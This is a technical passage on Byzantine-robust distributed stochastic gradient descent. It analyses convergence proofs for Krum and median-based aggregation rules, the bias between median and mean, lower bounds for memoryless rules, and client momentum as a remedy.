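An attacker could try to defeat the argument by making R enormous in rare rounds. Krum prevents this. Let M be the length of the longest honest vector in a round, with n = 20 and f = 4. An honest client's score is at most the sum of its squared distances to 14 other honest vectors, each at most (2M)², so the winning score is at most 56M². At least 10 of the winner's neighbours are honest, so at least one of them lies within √5.6 M, or about 2.4M, of the winner. Hence

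‖R‖ ≤ M + 2.4M = 3.4M.

M^r is at most the sum of the 16 honest lengths, each raised to the power r. Taking expectations gives

E‖R‖^r ≤ 16 × 3.4^r × E‖g_1‖^r,

which is condition (ii). The factor is about 2,000 for r = 4, but the theorem only needs it to be finite.

### From bounded parameters to a vanishing gradient

In a bounded region, the first three derivatives of F are bounded too. A Taylor expansion then gives, for some constant K,

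E[F(x_next)] ≤ F(x) − γ⟨∇F(x), E R⟩ + γ²K.

By condition (i), the inner product is at least (1 − sin α)‖∇F(x)‖². The expected increases in F therefore have a finite sum, so F(x_t) converges by the quasi-martingale theorem. It also follows that the sum of γ_t‖∇F(x_t)‖² over all rounds is finite. Since the step sizes sum to infinity, the gradient must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to zero.

The gradient could still grow large from time to time. To rule this out, Blanchard and colleagues apply the same theorem to ‖∇F(x_t)‖², which is where they use the third derivative of F. This sequence also converges, and its limit must be zero. The step again requires E R to lie in the ball around the gradient, because ‖E R‖ has to shrink along with ‖∇F‖. This stage uses no power of ‖R‖ above the second.

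### Noise with a variance but no third moment

Let X be a random number with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 3/2 and its second moment is 3, so its variance is 3/4. Its third moment is the integral of 3/x from 1 to infinity, which diverges. On average, X exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million.

Suppose the model has one parameter and each honest client i draws its own X_i and sends

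g_i = ∇F(x) × (1 + 0.05(X_i − 3/2)).

The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 4% of the gradient. In the running example, Assumption 4 then holds with α of about 24°. But E|g_1|³ is infinite wherever the gradient is not zero, so Assumption 3 fails and Proposition 2 does not apply.

Training itself still works here. Krum's output R has a finite fourth moment, although a single honest gradient lacks a finite third. The 15 shortest honest vectors are enough to bound the winning score, so ‖R‖ is at most about 3.5 times the length of the second-longest honest vector. That length is large only if two honest clients draw large values in the same round. The probability that both exceed x falls like x⁻⁶, so R has finite moments up to the fifth.

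A different choice of u removes the need for higher moments altogether. Let v be the squared distance from x to the ball of radius √D around the origin, and let P be the point of the ball nearest to x. The distance from x_next to the ball is at most its distance to P, so

v_next ≤ ‖x − γR − P‖² = v − 2γ⟨x − P, R⟩ + γ²‖R‖².

Outside the ball, x − P points in the same direction as x, so the inward pull works as before, and the highest power of ‖R‖ is now the second. The rest of the first stage works with v in place of u. Proposition 2, including its almost-sure conclusion, therefore holds even if Assumption 3 covers only r = 2. Neither Bottou nor Blanchard and colleagues use this argument in the non-convex case. For convex losses, Bottou uses the squared distance from the parameters to the minimum and needs only the second moment.

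### A theorem that needs only the second moment

Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, drop the first stage entirely. They assume that F is L-smooth and never falls below some value F_low. The smoothness inequality then holds everywhere, so it does not matter how far the parameters travel. From the rule they require condition (i) and, in place of condition (ii), a single bound

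E‖R‖² ≤ c E‖g_1‖²

for some constant c. Krum satisfies it in the running example with c of about 17, which follows from the bound of 8.6σ² on its expected squared distance from the honest average. Taking expectations in the smoothness inequality gives

E[F(x_next)] ≤ F(x) − γ(1 − sin α)‖∇F(x)‖² + (Lcγ²/2) E‖g_1‖².

The inequality is quadratic in the step, so third and fourth moments never arise. For the last factor, Roberts and Smyth assume

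E‖g_1‖² ≤ 2A(F(x) − F_low) + B‖∇F(x)‖² + C,

which lets the noise grow with the loss and with the gradient. Ordinary noise of variance σ² is the case A = 0, B = 1, C = σ². The heavy-tailed example above fits with A = C = 0 and B just over 1.

The theorem requires step sizes γ_t that never increase, start no higher than (1 − sin α)/(LBc) and have a finite sum of squares, with t × γ_t tending to infinity. Under these conditions, the smallest value of E‖∇F(x_t)‖ over the first K rounds tends to zero as K grows. If γ_t is proportional to t^(−p), with p between 1/2 and 1, that value falls at least as fast as K^(−(1−p)/2). With p just above 1/2, the rate is close to K^(−1/4), the standard worst-case rate for SGD without attackers. Halving the bound then takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with about a million times as many when p = 0.9.

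| | Blanchard and colleagues | Roberts and Smyth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Three continuous derivatives, bounded below, rising outwards far from the origin | L-smooth and bounded below |
| Moments of honest gradients | Second, third and fourth | Second |
| Step sizes t^(−p) | 1/2 < p ≤ 1 | 1/2 < p < 1 |
| Condition (i) | In every round | In every round |
| What tends to zero | The gradient, almost surely | The smallest expected gradient norm so far |
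| Rate | None | K^(−(1−p)/2) |

The two sets of assumptions on the loss overlap, but neither contains the other. Roberts and Smyth point out that Assumption 5 excludes networks with softmax activations, which have flat asymptotes. L-smoothness excludes losses that grow faster than quadratically, such as x⁴, which Assumption 5 allows.

The conclusion is weaker in two ways. First, convergence in expectation does not imply almost-sure convergence. If the gradient norm in round t were 1 with probability 1/t and 0 otherwise, independently in each round, its expectation would tend to zero, but with probability 1 it would equal 1 infinitely often. Second, the theorem concerns the best round so far, and the server does not know which round that is. Roberts and Smyth partly fix the second problem by drawing a round at random, with probabilities roughly proportional to the step sizes. The expected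 gradient norm at the drawn model then also tends to zero.

### Why the progress condition has to stay

Roberts and Smyth do not list Assumption 4, but they note that proofs of resilience for Krum and the geometric median need a similar assumption. Their theorem assumes that condition (i) holds in every round, whereas Blanchard and colleagues use Assumption 4 to establish that condition.

Assumption 4 requires the noise to vanish at every stationary point, including saddle points and maxima, so all the examples in a batch would need to have the same gradient there. If F is L-smooth, the gradient norm at distance r from a stationary point is at most Lr, so noise of constant size σ also violates the assumption everywhere within distance ησ/L of that point.

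The assumption does more than simplify the proof. Suppose half of the training examples have loss (x − 1)²/2, the other half have loss (x + 1)²/2, and each client draws one example per round. The average loss is (x² + 1)/2, which has gradient x and is smallest at x = 0. An honest client sends x − 1 or x + 1 with equal probability, so σ = 1 for every x. With suitable step sizes, every assumption of Proposition 2 except the fourth holds, and all moments of the noise are finite.

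Let the four Byzantine clients in the running example always send x + 1, and give them the lowest client numbers, which Krum uses to break ties. Krum picks whichever value more clients sent, so it outputs x + 1 if at least 6 of the 16 honest clients send it too. This happens in about 89.5% of rounds, so

E R ≈ x + 0.79.

Training converges to x = −0.79, where the true gradient is −0.79. Between x = −0.79 and 0, the average step increases the loss. Krum therefore fails to reach a stationary point even though the noise is well-behaved, while in the earlier example it converges with noise that has no third moment.

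Blanchard and colleagues are aware of the limitation. They read Proposition 2 as showing that the parameters almost surely reach a basin where ‖∇F‖ ≤ ησ and the loss is "almost flat". But the proposition assumes the accuracy condition everywhere and concludes that the gradient vanishes. A version of their reading does follow from the proof if the condition holds outside the basin, because F would keep falling on average for as long as the parameters stayed outside, which a non-negative loss cannot do forever. However, the proof does not show that the parameters stay in the basin once they enter it. The basin is also wide. In the last example it covers every x between −9.5 and 9.5, far more than the error of 0.79 that this attack causes.

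How often real training meets the condition depends on the rule and the batch size. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) tests minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f most tightly packed vectors. Guerraoui and colleagues give its constant as √8 f/(n − f), or about 0.7 in the running example, compared with 9.5 for Krum. Even with this smaller constant, the noise was too large to meet the condition when a quarter of the clients were Byzantine and batch sizes were at most 256. In a related test with 8 attackers among 20 clients, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%.

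One can also drop condition (i) and accept an error floor, as *Phocas* (Xie et al.) does. Its theorem requires neither vanishing noise nor bounds on higher moments, but it does not guarantee convergence to a stationary point.

### What a vanishing gradient leaves open

Even where the gradient tends to zero, the model may be poor. Saddle points and maxima are usually unstable limits, because a little noise in every direction pushes the parameters away from them. But the noise of SGD may not act in every direction, so Bottou cannot rule these limits out. Assumption 4 makes the problem worse because it requires the noise to fade at exactly those points.

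El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) objected to the whole approach in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, arguing that "convergence is not enough". A non-convex loss has many stationary points, and an attacker who cannot stop training from converging may still influence which one it reaches. The possible influence grows with the number of parameters d, because small deviations in many coordinates add up to a large one. In their experiments on two standard image datasets, rules with a convergence proof produced ineffective models.

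The AggregaThor *Supplementary proofs* distinguish two kinds of resilience. A rule is weakly resilient if the parameters almost surely converge to a stationary point. It is strongly resilient if each coordinate of its output is, on average, within order 1/√d of that coordinate in some honest gradient. Even with errors of that size in all d coordinates, the total distance does not grow with d. The strong definition limits how far an attacker can shift the output in each round, but it does not address the quality of the final model. Proposition 2 falls slightly short of the weak definition. It shows that the gradient vanishes and the parameters stay bounded, but the parameters could still drift along a flat valley without converging.

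A proof can exclude saddle points by controlling curvature as well. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, finds points where

‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ε and no direction has curvature below −√ε.

For ε = 0.01, the loss may curve downwards by at most 0.1 in any direction. The saddle of (x² − y²)/2 at the origin exceeds this limit because its curvature along y is −1.

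SafeguardSGD keeps a running sum of each client's gradients over two windows of rounds. The server permanently removes any client whose sum strays too far from a typical one, averages the gradients of the rest and adds a little Gaussian noise to help the parameters leave saddle points. With high probability, at least a constant fraction of the rounds produce a point of the required kind. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is

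(F(x_0) − F_min) × (d/ε⁴) × ((f/n)² + 1/n),

for any Byzantine share f/n below one half. In the running example, the last factor is 0.09, compared with 0.05 if all 20 clients were honest, so the attackers nearly double the bound. The factor d is the price of the curvature guarantee; for a small gradient alone it disappears.

The noise assumption is weaker than those above in one respect and stronger in another. Allen-Zhu and colleagues do not need the noise to vanish at stationary points, because noise in honest gradients partly cancels when the server adds up many rounds, while a steady bias accumulates. But they require every honest gradient to lie within a fixed distance V of the true one. They add that a Gaussian-type tail would also suffice, where the probability of an error above t is at most 2 exp(−t²/(2V²)). Noise with density 3x⁻⁴ violates both conditions, since its tail falls only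 like t⁻³. The guarantee answers the objection of El Mhamdi and colleagues only for saddle points and maxima where the loss curves downwards steeply enough, because a poor local minimum still passes both the gradient and the curvature test.

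## Median rules that miss the mean with no attacker present

The convergence proof for Krum assumes that gradient noise fades near a stationary point. Median-based rules can fail to converge to a stationary point even when every client is honest. The training loss is an average over clients, so its gradient is the mean of the clients' gradients. A server that uses the median stops changing the model where the median is zero, but the mean may not be zero there. The median–mean gap is the difference between the expected median and the true gradient.

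### More clients do not close the gap

Averaging over more clients brings the result closer to the mean because independent errors cancel. The median also becomes less noisy with more clients, but it converges to the median of the gradient distribution, which differs from the mean if the distribution is skewed.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives several examples with IID data and no attackers. In the simplest, an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients take part. Their squared error is therefore 1, while the average of n clients has an expected squared error of 1/n.

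This example alone does not stop training from converging. The two outputs are equally likely, so their errors cancel over many rounds if the step size shrinks. The errors do not cancel when one output is more likely than the other. If +1 has probability 0.6 and −1 has probability 0.4, the mean is 0.2, which is also the expected value of a single client's update. The median has an expected value of 0.63 with 19 clients and 0.96 with 99.

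Another example uses the previous section's heavy-tailed distribution with no third moment, which has density 3z⁻⁴ for z ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. In the corresponding training problem, each example z comes from this distribution and has loss (x − z)²/2, where x is the model parameter. The gradient is x − z, so the average loss is smallest at x = 1.5. If each client draws one example per round and the step size shrinks suitably, training with the median converges to the expected median of the clients' draws.

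| Clients | Where training converges | True gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.35 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 1.31 | −0.19 |
| 20 | 1.27 | −0.23 |
| No limit | 1.26 | −0.24 |

Here adding clients makes the final model slightly worse.

The geometric median gives the same results, because it equals the median in one dimension. The trimmed mean is also biased if the server cuts a fixed share of the values. With a fifth cut at each end, its output approaches 1.30 as the number of clients grows. Krum's output approaches 1.23 if the server allows for one attacker in five, because Krum then ignores the fifth of the vectors farthest from each candidate, and these come mostly from the long upper tail. If the server allows for no attackers (f = 0), Krum ignores only one vector for each candidate, and its output approaches the correct 1.5. Krum's bias therefore comes from its allowance for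 attackers, a setting the median does not have.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove (Theorem I) that there are convex problems with bounded noise variance where ordinary distributed SGD converges to the optimum, but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum almost surely do not, even if no client is Byzantine. This holds for any number of clients, except that the median needs at least three, because with one or two it is the average. Non-convex theorems also cover convex losses, so no such theorem can guarantee that these rules reach a stationary point if it assumes only smoothness and bounded variance.

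### Rare digits

The same bias can keep the model from learning rare kinds of data. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of the ten handwritten digits. They removed images from both the training and the test set so that each digit was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the remaining training images and divided them equally among 16 clients, so the clients' data were IID. No client was Byzantine, and each computed its gradient on one image per round for 800 rounds.

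The median, geometric median and Krum all reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits in the data. On average, 12 of the 16 gradients in a round came from those two digits, and gradients from the same digit are much closer to each other than gradients from different digits are. The rules therefore kept returning values typical of the common digits, and the model never learned the other eight.

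The trimmed mean and centred clipping had no such ceiling. Centred clipping limits how far each vector can be from a reference point, usually the previous update, and then averages the vectors. The experiment may overstate how well both rules perform. By default, the share of values trimmed equalled the share of attackers, which was zero here, so the trimmed mean was just the plain average unless the experimenters changed the default. The default clipping radius was 100, which may have left most gradients unchanged. The experiment is strong evidence against the median on imbalanced data, but weaker evidence that the alternatives would still learn rare digits when tuned to resist attacks.

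On balanced data, the damage can be small. Xie and colleagues trained a network on ordinary MNIST with 20 honest clients and found only tiny differences between the rules. The geometric median matched averaging, the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest.

### Clients with different data

With non-IID data, the median and mean of the clients' gradients can differ even without any randomness. Suppose five honest clients have losses (x − a)²/2, with a = 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. Their gradients are x, x, x, x − 10 and x − 10, so the median is x and the mean is x − 4. Training with the median stops at x = 0, where the average loss has gradient −4. The average loss there is 20, compared with 12 at its minimum, x = 4. Copying each client a hundred times would not change the median or the mean.

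*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses three-client examples of this kind to show that the median need not converge to a stationary point. It also studies sign SGD, in which each client saves communication by sending only the sign of each coordinate of its gradient. The server then moves each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction of the majority. If the number of clients is odd and the median is not zero, the majority sign is the sign of the median. Sign SGD therefore has the same problem, and in the five-client example it also moves towards x = 0.

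Their bounds show how the gap enters a convergence proof. Let M_t be the coordinate-wise median in round t, d the number of parameters and σ_m² a bound on the variance of the median in each coordinate. The loss must be L-smooth, and each client's gradient must be unbiased for that client's own loss. The 2020 conference version of *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* proves that, for large T and a step size of 1/√(Td), training with the median satisfies

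average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2√(d/T) × (F(x_0) − F_min + Lσ_m²) + average of E‖E[M_t] − ∇F(x_t)‖².

The expectation of M_t is conditional on the parameters x_t. This is the descent argument for SGD with a biased update, where the bias is the gap between the median and the mean. The other error terms shrink as the number of rounds grows, so the squared gap is the error floor. In the five-client example the gap is 4 at every x, so the floor is 16. Training stops at a point where the squared gradient is exactly 16, so a sharper proof could not lower the floor without further assumptions.

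For sign SGD, the corresponding bound is

average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖₁ ≤ (3/2)√(dL(F(x_0) − F_min)/T) + 2dσ_m + 2 × average of E‖E[M_t] − ∇F(x_t)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The term 2dσ_m also stays as T grows, because a sign has the same size however small or noisy the median is. Larger batches reduce this term.

Both gaps vanish if all clients draw their gradients from the same symmetric distribution with a single peak. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for the median and sign SGD assumed identical data to keep the median close to the mean.

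### Adding noise to the gradients

The remedy that Chen, Chen and colleagues propose is for each client to add random noise to every coordinate before sending its gradient. The noise has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as a Gaussian, and a standard deviation of τ. They prove that for an odd number of fixed values u_1, …, u_n, the expected median after adding the noise is

mean of the u_i + O(max |u_i − u_j|²/τ).

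The median normally depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. With wide noise, distance matters too, because when a client's value rises, the probability that its noisy value exceeds a given point rises roughly in proportion. Each client then influences the median according to its value, as it would influence an average.

Take a large population of clients in which 60% have a = 0 and 40% have a = 10, the same proportions as in the five-client example. With Gaussian noise, training converges to these points:

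| Noise τ | Where training converges | True gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −3.03 |
| 2 | 1.93 | −2.07 |
| 5 | 3.63 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 3.92 | −0.08 |

To nearly close the gap, the noise has to be about as large as the difference between the clients.

The main cost is slower training. If the coordinates of the gradients are bounded and the step size γ is at most 1/(2L), the conference version of *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* gives the bound

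average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(x_0) − F_min)/(γT) + O(d/τ²) + O(γdτ²).

The term d/τ² comes from the remaining gap and γdτ² from the added noise. Any fixed τ leaves an error floor, so τ has to grow with the number of rounds T. The best choice is τ = (Td)^(1/6), which gives a rate of d^(2/3)/T^(1/3), compared with √d/√T for ordinary SGD. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many rounds, whereas SGD needs 4 times as many.

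The noise can also weaken the defence against attackers, and the convergence theorem assumes there are none. Suppose the 16 honest clients in the running example all have the same exact gradient. Without noise, four attackers cannot move the median. With Gaussian noise, they can shift it by about 0.31τ, or 3.1 for τ = 10. Since τ has to grow with T, the theorem does not extend to training under attack.

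When honest clients disagree, however, some noise can protect the median. Suppose the honest clients are split 60/40 as before, and attackers make up a fifth of all clients. Without noise, the attackers can move the stopping point from 0 to 10, because they and the clients with a = 10 together cast 52% of the votes. With τ = 10, they can move it only from 3.9 to 7.5, which is closer than 10 to the correct value of 4. Chen, Chen and colleagues expect a trade-off of this kind but leave quantifying it to future work.

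The 2019 preprint tested the remedy with sign SGD on MNIST, giving each client images of only one or two digits. Without noise, the gradient stopped shrinking and accuracy was very poor. Adding a little noise, or computing gradients on random batches instead of all the data, improved both. The preprint notes that the noise was too small to close the gap between median and mean, so it may have helped partly by moving the parameters through a wider range of values.

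### What the positive results assume

Several theorems nevertheless guarantee that medians work. Xie and colleagues prove that the coordinate-wise median is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if √(n − f) × σ < ‖∇F(x)‖. Less than half of the values in a coordinate are false, so the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest value. Its squared error is therefore at most the sum of all the honest values' squared errors, the same crude bound as in the Krum proof. Adding up the coordinates and taking expectations gives

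E‖R − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ (n − f)σ²,

or 16σ² in the running example.

This argument allows for an error of up to 4σ and requires the gradient to be larger than that, without comparing the median with the mean. For the density 3x⁻⁴, σ is about 0.87, so the condition holds only where the gradient exceeds 3.5. Training with 20 clients converges to a point where the gradient is 0.23, far too small for the theorem to apply. Xie and colleagues prove convergence by reusing the 2017 theorem, which requires the condition at every x and so excludes this example.

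Because the proof treats each coordinate separately, it also covers a stronger attack, in which the attacker may replace up to f values in every coordinate and choose different clients in each one. Xie and colleagues call resistance to this attack dimensional Byzantine resilience. With 20 clients and 4 false values per coordinate, five coordinates are enough to put a false value in every client's vector. Krum then fails because it returns one of the vectors it received, but the coordinate-wise median still works because 16 of the 20 values in each coordinate are honest. Their paper *Phocas* gives the example of transmission errors that flip individual bits. It also proves that the trimmed mean has this resilience, with an expected squared error of at most 1.1σ² when n = 20, f = 4 and the server cuts 4 values at each end.

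To show that the median gets close to the mean, one has to limit how lopsided the noise is. Yin and colleagues do this with the absolute skewness. Let X be one coordinate of the gradient on a single example, with standard deviation σ_1. Its absolute skewness is

S = E|X − E X|³/σ_1³.

The ratio E|X − μ|³/σ³ is 1 for the fair ±1 coin and about 1.6 for a Gaussian. It is 2.7 for the sparse gradient from the first section, which is 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise, and it is infinite for the density 3x⁻⁴.

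In their setting, each client holds b examples from the same distribution and sends the average gradient over all of them. An honest client's value in a coordinate then has a standard deviation of σ_1/√b. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, which measures how quickly averages become Gaussian, the probability that this value lies below the true gradient differs from 1/2 by at most

0.4748 × S/√b.

With few clients, chance adds an error of order 1/√n to the share of values below the true gradient, and the attackers can shift that share by an amount of order f/n. Near the centre of a Gaussian, a small shift δ in the share moves the median by about 2.5δ standard deviations. The distance from the median to the true gradient is therefore of order

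(σ_1/√b) × (S/√b + 1/√n + f/n) = σ_1 × (S/b + 1/√(nb) + (f/n)/√b).

The third moment produces the term S/b, which does not contain n, so adding clients cannot remove this part of the error. For the sparse gradient, σ_1 is 3, and the bound on the gap is about 0.1 for b = 100 and 0.001 for b = 10,000. The bound is useless for a single example (b = 1). The same is true of the fair coin, where skewness alone can then move the share by 0.47, leaving almost no room before the median reaches the edge of the distribution.

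In Yin and colleagues' analysis, clients reuse their data, so the bound has to hold at all parameter vectors at once. This changes it from 1/√(nb) to √(d/(nb)), up to logarithmic factors. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates the result as a guarantee that the median is within some distance Δ of the true gradient in every round. The descent inequality then gives an error floor of Δ² for non-convex losses. More data per client lowers this floor, but more rounds do not.

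Much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues prove that every algorithm has an error of at least order (f/n)/√b + √(d/(nb)), so a better rule could reduce only the S/b term. With moderate skewness, that term no longer affects the order of the error once each client has about as many examples as there are clients.

For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues assume sub-exponential tails, so the probability of a deviation larger than t falls at least exponentially in t. This is a much stronger assumption than a finite third moment. The bound has no separate skewness term because values far from the mean are so rare that trimming a share β of all values changes the average by only about β/√b, up to logarithms. If the server sets β in proportion to f/n, the attackers' term in the bound already covers this loss.

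The rates depend on these assumptions. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if one bounds only the covariance of the gradients, the errors of the median and trimmed mean grow with the square root of f/n instead of f/n. This factor is 0.45 instead of 0.2 in the running example, and 0.1 instead of 0.01 with 1% attackers.

### Large batches

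Larger batches help with these counterexamples, because the average of many independent gradients with finite variance is nearly Gaussian, and a Gaussian has the same mean and median. This works even for the density 3x⁻⁴, but its third moment is infinite, so the Berry–Esseen bound gives no rate of convergence. Karimireddy and colleagues write that medians and Krum may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where the noise often has several peaks or heavy tails.

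However, larger batches do not make clients' true gradients symmetric around their mean. In the five-client example, the median is off by 4 even though every gradient is exact. Many federated clients also compute exact gradients because, as Chen, Chen and colleagues observe, a phone may hold so little data that it uses all of it in every round.

Larger batches can widen the gap, because sampling noise has the same smoothing effect as the noise that clients add on purpose. Suppose that in the 60/40 population, each client's examples are Gaussian around its value of a with a standard deviation of 10. With a batch of one example, the noise is 10 and training converges to x = 3.92, close to the minimum at 4. With a batch of 25, the noise falls to 2 and training converges to 1.93. With a batch of 100, it converges to 0.97. The resilience condition of Xie and colleagues and the error bound of Yin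 and colleagues both give reason to use large batches, but in this population larger batches move the final model away from the minimum of the average loss.

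## The lower bound for rules without memory, and the momentum proofs that answer it

Definitions such as (α, f)-Byzantine resilience limit the error in a single round, but small errors that always point the same way add up over thousands of rounds. In the running example, the attackers shift the median by about 0.31σ, which is hard to distinguish in any one round from the noise of about 0.25σ in the honest average. Over 10,000 rounds with step size γ, the noise moves the parameter by about 25γσ, while the shift would move it by 3,100γσ if no gradient counteracted it. Published attacks exploit this build-up, and they clearly lowered the accuracy of every robust rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested without momentum on a standard image dataset.

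They also proved that no cleverer rule can avoid the problem if it ignores which client sent which vector in earlier rounds.

### Honest noise can hide a consistent shift

A training method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when one shuffles the clients' gradients within each round, with a different shuffle for every round. Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have this property, because they use only the current round and treat all clients alike. (A rule that breaks ties by client number is a technical exception, but the numbers carry no information unless the server tracks them over time.)

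Write δ = f/n for the Byzantine share. A loss is μ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least μ in every direction, which makes it about as easy to minimize as a loss can be. Theorem II of Karimireddy and colleagues states that for every permutation-invariant method there is a μ-strongly convex problem, with noise variance at most σ², on which the output after t rounds satisfies

E[F(x_t)] − F_min ≥ Ω(δσ²/μ),

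provided that δn ≥ 4(1 + log t). Here Ω means "at least a constant times".

The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server but have different solutions. With n = 20, f = 4 and σ = μ = 1, they are as follows.

- **Problem A.** All 20 clients are honest. Each client's gradient is x − 5.48 with probability 1/30 and x otherwise. The true gradient is x − 0.18, so the loss is smallest at x = 0.18.
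- **Problem B.** The 16 honest clients always send x, so the loss is smallest at x = 0. In each round the four Byzantine clients draw a random number with the same distribution as the number of outliers in Problem A. That many of them send x − 5.48, and the others send x.

The imitation works as long as the random number never exceeds four. The number averages 0.67 and exceeds four in only about 0.04% of rounds, so with probability one half it stays at or below four for about 1,650 rounds. During that time the server receives the same collections of vectors in both problems. A permutation-invariant method must then produce the same output in both, and no output is close to both 0.18 and 0. Averaging solves Problem A and fails on Problem B, while the median does the opposite.

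A server that keeps a record for each client can easily tell the problems apart, because after 300 rounds each client in Problem A has sent about ten outliers, while 16 clients in Problem B have sent none.

In the general proof, outliers have probability δ/6 and the two minima are σ√(δ/6)/μ apart. Tracking the constants shows that on at least one of the problems the expected loss exceeds its minimum by δσ²/(96μ) or more. The expected squared gradient is then at least δσ²/48, whatever μ is. Both losses are smooth, so a non-convex theorem that assumes only smoothness and bounded variance cannot rule out an error floor of order δσ² for these methods. In the running example, δσ²/48 is about 0.004σ². The bound of 8.6σ² on the squared distance between Krum's output and the honest average is some 2,000 times larger, so the theorem shows that a floor exists but gives little idea of how high it is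 for a particular rule.

The condition on n is stricter than it needs to be. With four attackers among 20 clients, it covers only the first round, and covering 10,000 rounds requires 41 attackers, or 205 clients at the same Byzantine share. The direct calculation above covers 1,650 rounds with just 20 clients. Making the outliers rarer, about 1 in 115, extends this to a million rounds but cuts the guaranteed error to roughly a quarter.

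Memory helps only if the server or the clients keep it separately for each client. If the server instead applies momentum to the output of a robust rule, each update is a running average of past outputs. Shuffling the clients still doesn't change the updates, so the lower bound applies. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, analyse this kind of method and find the same limitation in their upper bound, which contains an error floor, set by the aggregation rule, that no choice of momentum or step size removes. In their tests on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with 40 clients of which 8 or 12 were Byzantine, server momentum still reached higher accuracy than client momentum within 6,000 rounds. The attacks in those tests may have been much weaker than the worst case.

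### Client momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each client to keep its own running average. Instead of its newest gradient g_i, honest client i sends

m_i,t = α g_i,t + (1 − α) m_i,t−1.

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the angle α in the 2017 definition. The momentum m_i averages roughly the last 1/α gradients, so independent noise largely cancels while a consistent shift remains.

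To turn this into a convergence proof, one needs a rule whose error shrinks as the honest vectors move closer together. Suppose the honest vectors are independent and any two of them, fixed in advance, have an expected squared distance of at most ρ². A rule with output R is a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine share δ up to δ_max,

E‖R − m̄‖² ≤ cδρ²,

where m̄ is the average of the honest vectors. With no attackers, such a rule has to return the exact average, which Krum and the medians do not. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve an error below order δρ², using another pair of indistinguishable cases. For plain gradients ρ² is 2σ², which gives the same order, δσ², as the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods.

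Momentum reduces ρ². With IID data, all honest clients compute gradients of the same loss at the same x, so the difference D between two clients' momentums contains only noise:

E‖D_t‖² ≤ (1 − α)² E‖D_t−1‖² + 2α²σ².

Each round adds 2α²σ² and removes a share of about 2α of what was there, so the squared distance settles near ασ². For α = 0.01, that is 200 times smaller than the 2σ² between plain gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, which gives their aggregation-error lemma:

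**E‖R_t − m̄_t‖² ≤ 2cδσ² (α + (1 − α)^(t−1)).**

The second term comes from the first round, in which clients send a plain gradient, and it fades after a few multiples of 1/α rounds. An attacker can still shift the output in the same direction every round, but the shift it can hide is now of order √α σ instead of σ.

A small α has a cost, because the momentum also contains gradients from earlier parameter vectors. Let s_t = m̄_t − ∇F(x_t) be the error of the honest average, which includes this staleness. One update changes the gradient by at most Lγ‖R‖, and the average lags about 1/α rounds behind, so the staleness is roughly Lγ/α times the size of a typical update. Karimireddy and colleagues keep the ratio constant by setting α = 8Lγ. They then prove that

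E‖s_t‖² ≤ (1 − 2α/5) E‖s_t−1‖² + (α/10)(E‖∇F(x_t−1)‖² + E‖R_t−1 − m̄_t−1‖²) + 2α²σ²/n.

If the quantities on the right change slowly, E‖s_t‖² settles at or below a quarter of the squared gradient, plus a quarter of the squared aggregation error, plus 5ασ²/n. The descent inequality for this method is

F(x_next) ≤ F(x) − (γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + γ‖s‖² + γ‖R − m̄‖².

The part of s that is proportional to the gradient therefore uses up half of the guaranteed decrease, which slows training but does not stop it. Adding up the rounds gives, apart from smaller terms,

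average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O((F(x_0) − F_min + cδσ²/L)/(γT)) + O(ασ²(1/n + cδ)).

Unlike the squared bias of a memoryless rule, the last term shrinks with the step size, because α is proportional to γ. Choosing both of order 1/√T makes the two terms shrink together. If one treats c, L and the starting loss as constants, the result is

**average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ O(√((σ²/T)(1/n + δ))).**

The bound no longer has an error floor, and halving it takes four times as many rounds, as in ordinary SGD. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, 1/n + δ is 0.25, compared with 0.05 with no attackers, so reaching the same bound takes about five times as many rounds if c is close to 1. Adding clients reduces only the 1/n part. A fixed α, which is common in practice, leaves an error floor proportional to α.

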